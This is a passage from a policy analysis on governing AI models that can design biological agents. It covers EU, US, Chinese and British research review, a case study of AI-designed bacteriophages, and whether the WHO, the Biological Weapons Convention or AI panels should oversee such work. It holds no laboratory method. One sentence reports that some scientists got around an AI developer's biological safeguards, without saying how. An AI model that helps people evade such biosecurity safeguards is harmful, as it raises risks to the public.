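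A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a convenient way for developers to show compliance with the Act. Signatories must always consider four risks, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate the model against that level, and go ahead only if it passes. They also send a report to the Commission's AI Office.

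Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this obligation under the Act with fines and by restricting or withdrawing a model. The obligation still differs from research review because the developer sets the acceptable level of risk, decides whether the model meets it, and does not need the AI Office's approval before training or releasing the model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to models already on the market.

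The Act exempts most scientific work. It does not apply to AI models that developers create and use solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. These exemptions are meant to protect academic freedom and let companies experiment. As a result, a university could train a model to design viruses and use it in its own laboratory, and the Act would not require it to assess the biological risk.

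If the university released the model to the public, the exemption might no longer apply, but the heavier duties probably would not apply either. Those duties are for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes DNA is powerful within a narrow field, and most biological AI models also need far less computing power than the threshold. The EU's most detailed rules on biological risk therefore cover chatbots that might coach a beginner, but not the specialised tools that worried the scientists in Trieste.

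The proposed EU Biotech Act is unlikely to change this. *On Tech Ethics Podcast on the EU Biotech Act*, from CITI Program, an American provider of research ethics training, describes it as a health biotechnology proposal to streamline clinical trials and boost biomanufacturing. The Commission's text of December 2025 also includes biosecurity rules for suppliers of synthetic DNA, but these would not make anyone responsible for reviewing the AI model that produced a design.

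### Why a check on a finished model is a different thing

The American counterpart to the EU's duties is the voluntary pre-release access framework of June 2026. Under it, a government tester can only report on a model as it is, whereas a research reviewer can ask whether the developers need the dangerous data and whether they should publish the model.

China's measures allow a project to skip the second-level expert review if the government already regulates it through registration or approval, for example as a generative AI service, and if that process covers ethical compliance. This avoids duplication, but it may be a poor substitute for expert review in biology. A regulator who checks a chatbot for harmful political content before its launch may not be competent to assess whether it could help someone culture a pathogen.

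Companies have proposed stronger checks of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 under which developers of the most advanced models would test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and be accountable to a government agency. This could come close to review, depending on the agency's powers, but it would cover only the leading developers.

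Research review may also help AI developers identify legitimate users, a purpose that governments seem to have overlooked. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models. The company did not claim that they meant any harm. A developer has no good way to distinguish such people from someone dangerous. If a committee had already approved their projects, its decision could serve as evidence that they had a legitimate reason for asking, and the company could give them access openly.

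### A funder that covers computational work

Britain is the other country that reviews computational research, through the conditions UKRI puts on its grants. The EU also asks applicants to its research programme, Horizon Europe, to declare work on AI and any potential for misuse, and can make funding depend on the result of its ethics and security checks.

UKRI asks the right question, which is whether someone could use the research to cause biological harm, but it asks only applicants for its funding. The Chinese government's measures apply to companies and universities however they are funded, but mostly cover other subjects. China could add biological misuse to its list of subjects with one sentence, while extending UKRI's question to private companies would probably require an act of Parliament.

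The table compares the rules by the kind of AI research they cover. It includes only rules on research review, plus the EU's duty on developers for comparison.

| Rules | Laboratory biology that uses AI | In silico research | Building biological AI models | Building general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2024 (replaced) | Required for listed agents and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Encouraged | Encouraged | Not covered |
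| US policy of 2026 | Required if potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Monitoring only, where relevant to biology |
| China, measures of 2023 and 2026 | Required if ethically risky | Required if ethically risky | Required if ethically risky | Required if ethically risky |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not covered | Exempt | Mostly exempt or outside the heavier duties | No review, but developers of the most capable models must assess biological risk |
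| UKRI policy statement | Required for risky grant applications | Required for risky grant applications | Required for risky grant applications | Not covered unless part of biological research |

### Who could have refused the bacteriophage project?

A reviewer might first have questioned the choice of training data for the Evo models. In China, developers who recognised an ethical risk in the project would have had to describe their data to a committee before training began. The committee could have refused the project, or approved it on condition that the data exclude viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. UKRI could have done the same if the developers had applied for its funding. In the United States, a university that chose to follow the 2024 guidance could have held such a review, but the 2026 policy does not require one. The AI Act would have exempted the training as research.

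The same reviewers could have considered the open release of Evo 2. A Chinese application must describe the software a project will produce and its expected users, so the committee would have seen the plan to publish. UKRI lists unrestricted access among its concerns. American agencies can attach conditions to any grant, but the 2026 policy does not direct them to consider the release of a model.

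More people could have intervened once the team decided to make the viruses. Under the 2026 American policy, the project might meet the first half of the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which lists seven outcomes. One is altering an agent's host range, and the new bacteriophages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus. The project would almost certainly not meet the second half, which requires serious harm to society, so the scientists would declare that the policy's restrictions did not apply. The national review body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year, but neither it nor the funding agency would have good grounds to reject this one.

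An American biosafety committee would have had a clearer opportunity to review the work. The NIH's current guidelines cover synthetic DNA work at institutions it supports, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the federal rules on synthetic DNA extend to viruses containing it. Unless one of the exemptions for low-risk work applied, the committee could have asked for stricter precautions or withheld approval. It would have been concerned with laboratory safety, so it would have had little reason to ask about the training data.

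A biosafety policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 may remove even this opportunity for review. The policy would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (NIH 2026). According to NIH's table of changes, it would apply only to research that involves a known or potential risk to human health, so a virus that infects only bacteria might not qualify. A cautious committee could argue that it does, because nobody fully knows the risks of a genome that has never existed in nature. The final policy would be clearer if NIH specified how to treat organisms designed by AI. Public comments closed on 19 October.

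China's second-level expert review might also have applied at this stage, because one of the new viruses could count as a new species. But the 2023 list includes new species only if they have a major effect, so the experts would probably not have reviewed the project.

Reviewers in any of these countries would very likely, and rightly, have approved the bacteriophages. A harder case would be a team that builds a similar model but chooses to keep viruses that infect people in its training data. In China or Britain, a committee or funder that understood the danger could refuse before training began. In the United States, the team could train and publish the model before facing any compulsory check. The first would come when somebody ordered the DNA or asked for federal money to make one of its designs.

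## Are the WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention the right places to govern AI research?

A Chinese ethics committee or a British funder can refuse to approve or fund a risky biological AI model, but most countries have no reviewer with that power, and people anywhere can download a model once its developers publish it. Only international cooperation could close these gaps in national rules, and experts disagree about where governments should cooperate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wants governments to strengthen existing biosecurity agreements, with the Biological Weapons Convention as an immediate priority, and to create new ones. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of threats, including those involving AI. Sceptics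 reply that organisations built to fight disease or ban weapons know too little about AI and work too slowly to oversee it, and some doubt that governments could reach a useful agreement in any forum.

### Expertise and authority

A reviewer judging whether a genome model is dangerous has to understand both what makes a virus harmful and how the model learns from data. Almost every country belongs to the WHO and the BWC, and both bodies can call on many people who know the biology but far fewer AI specialists. Nobody on the WHO's dual-use panel has a job title in AI, and the draft rules for the BWC's advisory committee favour biologists and arms-control experts.

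The WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) also have no authority over companies. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, points out that governments wrote the biological weapons treaties to control state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities. Universities, start-ups and contract laboratories can now do advanced work too, some of it with AI that designs proteins and organisms. INSS sees a "profound mismatch" between the treaties and the way biology now works, though it does not consider the treaties obsolete. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) adds that some sectors are almost entirely absent from discussions of the BWC.

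The shortage of AI specialists is the easier problem to solve. The OPCW put people from AI companies on its expert group, and a BWC working group could do the same. At two meetings that UNIDIR held with the BWC's secretariat in August 2026, outside specialists showed delegates practical tools (UNIDIR, 2026). One was an index from RAND that grades biological AI tools by risk, so that governments can spot the most dangerous ones early without restricting the rest. Another was the WHO's Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, which takes a government or institution through a series of steps and produces a risk score and a list of priorities. UNIDIR's description of the WHO tool doesn't mention AI. But if the WHO added something like RAND's grades, a university with no AI specialists could at least tell which of its projects needed outside help.

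A lack of money may be a bigger constraint. The Carnegie Endowment calls the BWC's resources meagre. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that new mechanisms will matter only if members have the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

The lack of authority over companies is harder to fix, but AI-specific international bodies have no such authority either, so this is not a reason to prefer them. Governments do have it, so an organisation's influence depends on whether it can persuade them to use it. The BWC has an advantage because a ministry that wanted to review biological AI models could present a recommendation made under the treaty as a way of meeting its duties under Article IV. Advice from a purely scientific panel would not have the same legal weight.

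### Five-year meetings and fast-moving models

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double more than eight times in the five years between BWC Review Conferences. However, the study measured software work, not biology, and the trend may not last.

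Gregory Koblentz, an American biosecurity scholar, made a similar objection before the current wave of AI models. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 2022 article he co-wrote praised the Biological Weapons Convention's broad scope but argued that the mechanisms for updating the treaty were no longer fit for purpose. It recommended "minilateral" strategies, in which a small group of committed countries acts without waiting for everyone else.

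Defenders of the BWC can reply that its scientific advice does not have to wait for Review Conferences. Under the draft text, the proposed committee would report every year. NTI notes that delegates made progress on this point in August 2026, although they had not finished negotiating the text. At UNIDIR's August meeting, people with experience of other advisory bodies recommended short briefs and informal briefings, which could reach diplomats sooner than a formal report. A yearly report would still miss individual models, but a funder mainly needs to know which abilities to look for, such as designing viruses that infect people. Those abilities change more slowly than the list of models.

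Another reply is that a norm does not have to keep up with each model. According to NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), the BWC's core definition of a biological weapon went largely uncontested for decades, even though countries struggled to verify each other's compliance. A rule on research could be just as general. BWC members might agree, for instance, that each country should have someone assess any model able to design human viruses before its developers release it. National reviewers would then choose and update the tests. This answers the objection for the principle but not for the detailed tests, which would still have to come from people who work faster than a Review Conference.

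National governments can be slow too. The White House missed its deadline for a new research policy by many months, and British ministers are still considering whether to make their DNA screening guidance compulsory. An international body that reported once a year would not seem especially slow by comparison.

### Access to biology and to AI

Many developing countries worry less about slow oversight than about oversight that keeps useful technology from them. They base their case on Article X, which gives BWC members a right to share in peaceful biology. *BWC Article X* (2025), a Johns Hopkins study, draws on statements that Cuba, Iran, Venezuela and Uganda made between 2022 and 2024. These countries object mainly to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions and embargoes, especially American ones. They argue that these measures violate the treaty by blocking imports of important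 biological and medical supplies and harming public health, science and the economy.

Export controls are an older grievance. During negotiations in the 1990s on a protocol to the BWC, some members saw the controls coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, as discrimination against poorer and non-aligned countries. A few wanted to abolish all restrictions on transfers between members. Britain and the United States reply that they already cooperate a good deal and do not restrict transfers for legitimate purposes.

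These complaints are about goods and sanctions, and they do not show that the same governments would oppose a review of AI models. But those governments would have good reasons to be suspicious of one. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. If reviewers in the countries that build the models decided what everyone else could use, other governments could not check whether a refusal was meant to protect safety or commercial advantage.

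The conflict is more acute for openly released models. The panel notes that developers in poorer countries have adapted such models for predicting crop yields and for medical imaging, without paying for the original training. Blocking a release would therefore deprive scientists in poorer countries of the kind of model they can most easily use, but a reviewer who allowed it could not recall the model later.

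Evo 2 may offer a partial solution. Its developers left some viruses out of the training data before releasing the model openly, and scientists everywhere could still use it for most work. However, the model is less useful to people who study the excluded viruses, some of whom work in the countries where the diseases do the most damage. A review system could reduce this problem by giving approved laboratories access to a fuller version, as long as laboratories in every region could realistically qualify.

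Negotiators have tried to address the broader complaint with a mechanism for international cooperation. In 2024 Canada and the Philippines, which were leading the talks, proposed a 20-member steering group, a voluntary trust fund, extra staff and a yearly meeting where every member could raise concerns. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement have long wanted a stronger cooperation committee. According to the Johns Hopkins study, most proposals were converging on a body that would help arrange cooperation but not judge whether a country was right to refuse a transfer.

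Such a fund could pay to train AI model reviewers in countries that have none, which would help address the complaint that only rich countries get to decide. It would not help a laboratory that had already been refused a model or a machine. Because contributions would be voluntary, the fund might also have very little to spend.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

The bacteriophage study led to new calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) dismisses these calls as "disconnected from reality". He argues that countries reach serious arms agreements only when their leaders share a sense of danger and want to act on it. The Cuban Missile Crisis created that sense of danger about nuclear weapons, and Lewis sees nothing comparable for AI. China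 and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States when the essay appeared on 31 August.

Lewis also thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder, so the United Nations, with its broad membership, is the wrong place to start. An agreement without China would have limited value, but China might negotiate mainly to slow down American developers. Checking compliance would be difficult because legitimate industries use the same equipment as weapons makers. People trying to control biological weapons in the past considered restricting breweries, and in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after misreading satellite images and soil samples.

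Finally, Lewis doubts that AI changes the threat as much as people fear. AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons, but they remain unpredictable and hard to deploy, and could infect the attacker. Lewis wrongly says that they have been used only in attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The argument that these drawbacks deter attacks is still reasonable for most governments, but it is less reassuring about a small group that wants to kill indiscriminately or a well-meaning laboratory that publishes something dangerous.

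Lewis was too pessimistic about talks with China, but so far has been right about treaties. The US and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about it, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). But their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

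There is also some evidence that the United States and China share a sense of danger. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, discusses their common concern about biological risks from AI. Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both countries would benefit from cooperating on openly released models that could help someone make a biological weapon. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* presented the September meeting as a chance for the two presidents to start filling a "leadership vacuum" on the subject. These experts favour cooperation, so their views do not prove that either government would accept limits.

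Some people want the US and China to hold talks on AI but not to sign a treaty. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes regular communication but warns that it can drift into binding commitments, which put countries that honour them at a disadvantage to those that don't. The BWC's history supports this concern, since the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers a public-health model to one based on arms control. Countries report outbreaks to one another without first agreeing to limit anything, and the planned US-China channel could work similarly.

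Much of Lewis's criticism does not apply to research review. A government can have its universities assess biological AI models without inspecting foreign laboratories or obtaining China's consent. China already requires ethics review of some AI research, and UKRI reviews risky biological projects in Britain. Neither needed a treaty to do so. International agreement would mainly reassure each country that it was not putting its own scientists at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is probably small if reviewers examine only a few models that can design dangerous viruses.

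In the essay, Lewis asks what governments should add to existing agreements, using the BWC as an example, and prefers this to a separate treaty on AI. That puts Lewis closer to the BWC's defenders than the opening suggests. But the warning about numbers still applies to those defenders, because the BWC has 189 members and its Working Group needs consensus.

### Bodies created for AI

If knowledge of AI matters most, governments could turn to bodies created to study it. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel published its preliminary report in July and will publish a full one in 2027. It can also issue shorter briefs on particular subjects, which makes it quicker than the proposed BWC committee.

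The panel has so far done little on biology. Its report lists malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by people outside government among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". The subjects it suggests for future briefs include child safety, the environment and space, but not biology. The list is open, however, and governments may set the panel new tasks.

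The panel's mandate would also limit what it could contribute. The General Assembly confined it to non-military matters, so it may study how a terrorist could misuse a genome model but not how an army could, whereas the BWC covers both. It must avoid prescribing policy, so it could describe the dangers of releasing such a model but not recommend that governments require a review first. The panel has the reverse of the WHO's staffing problem. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes members' backgrounds as technical AI, applied AI and safety, and AI policy and ethics, with no mention of biology.

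Governments' AI testing institutes have had an international network since 2024. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and most of the countries that worry about access are not members. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a narrower focus on measuring AI systems. They also dropped the word "safety" from the network's name.

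The published joint exercises of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have not covered biology. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes one that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another that tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In July 2026 the network published guidance on testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Some members, including Britain, test for biological risks at home and could share their methods through the network. But the network concentrates on finished general-purpose models and would need new expertise to assess a university's plan to train a model on viral genomes.

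The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, is more useful on biology. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarises its finding that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This figure helps in deciding how many models need review, because it suggests that most could go ahead with little scrutiny. However, the assessment does not extend to reviewing individual projects.

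A smaller private effort comes closest to combining the two kinds of expertise. NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, have set up a working group on how to test AI systems for dangerous biological abilities. Its experts come from the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and China, which does not belong to the network of state institutes. Koblentz proposed minilateral strategies for countries, and Lewis warns that private participants can turn negotiations into seminars, but this group is working on tests and has no agreement to negotiate. It cannot bind anyone, but it could produce tests that national reviewers adopt.

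None of these bodies could replace the WHO or the BWC in overseeing AI research in biology, but they could supply the tests and technical knowledge that both lack. The BWC places treaty obligations on its members, and the WHO has contacts with laboratories and health ministries. Governments would gain more by asking the UN panel for a brief on biological AI models and sending it to the BWC's advisers than by choosing a single institution.

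### Facts and priorities

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Experts do not know how much AI helps someone to make a biological weapon, so they cannot say how much a review would prevent. Better tests of models, and experiments with the people who use them, would help. There is also little information on whether controls keep peaceful scientists from what they need. BWC members have been invited since 2011 to report every two years on their cooperation, but according to the Johns Hopkins study, only 12 countries, the European Union and one international partnership had done so by 2024. Their 39 reports are too few to settle the argument between Cuba and the United States. Whether China would honour an agreement is also a factual question, but governments may be able to answer it only by trying one.

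Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. A country short of vaccines may value an open model more than a country with a large drug industry does, even if both see the same chance of misuse. A government's choice between a network of ten members and a treaty with 189 depends partly on whether it cares more about quick technical work or about having a say. Lewis and the R Street Institute worry a great deal that an agreement would restrain the United States while its rivals cheated, whereas NTI worries more that no one would lead on biological risk.

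When governments should act on AI risks depends on both facts and priorities. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either decide before the science is clear or wait until it may be too late. Research can shorten the wait, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime. Two governments could both understand the same assessment of a genome model, yet one could require review at once while the other waited for a proven case of harm.
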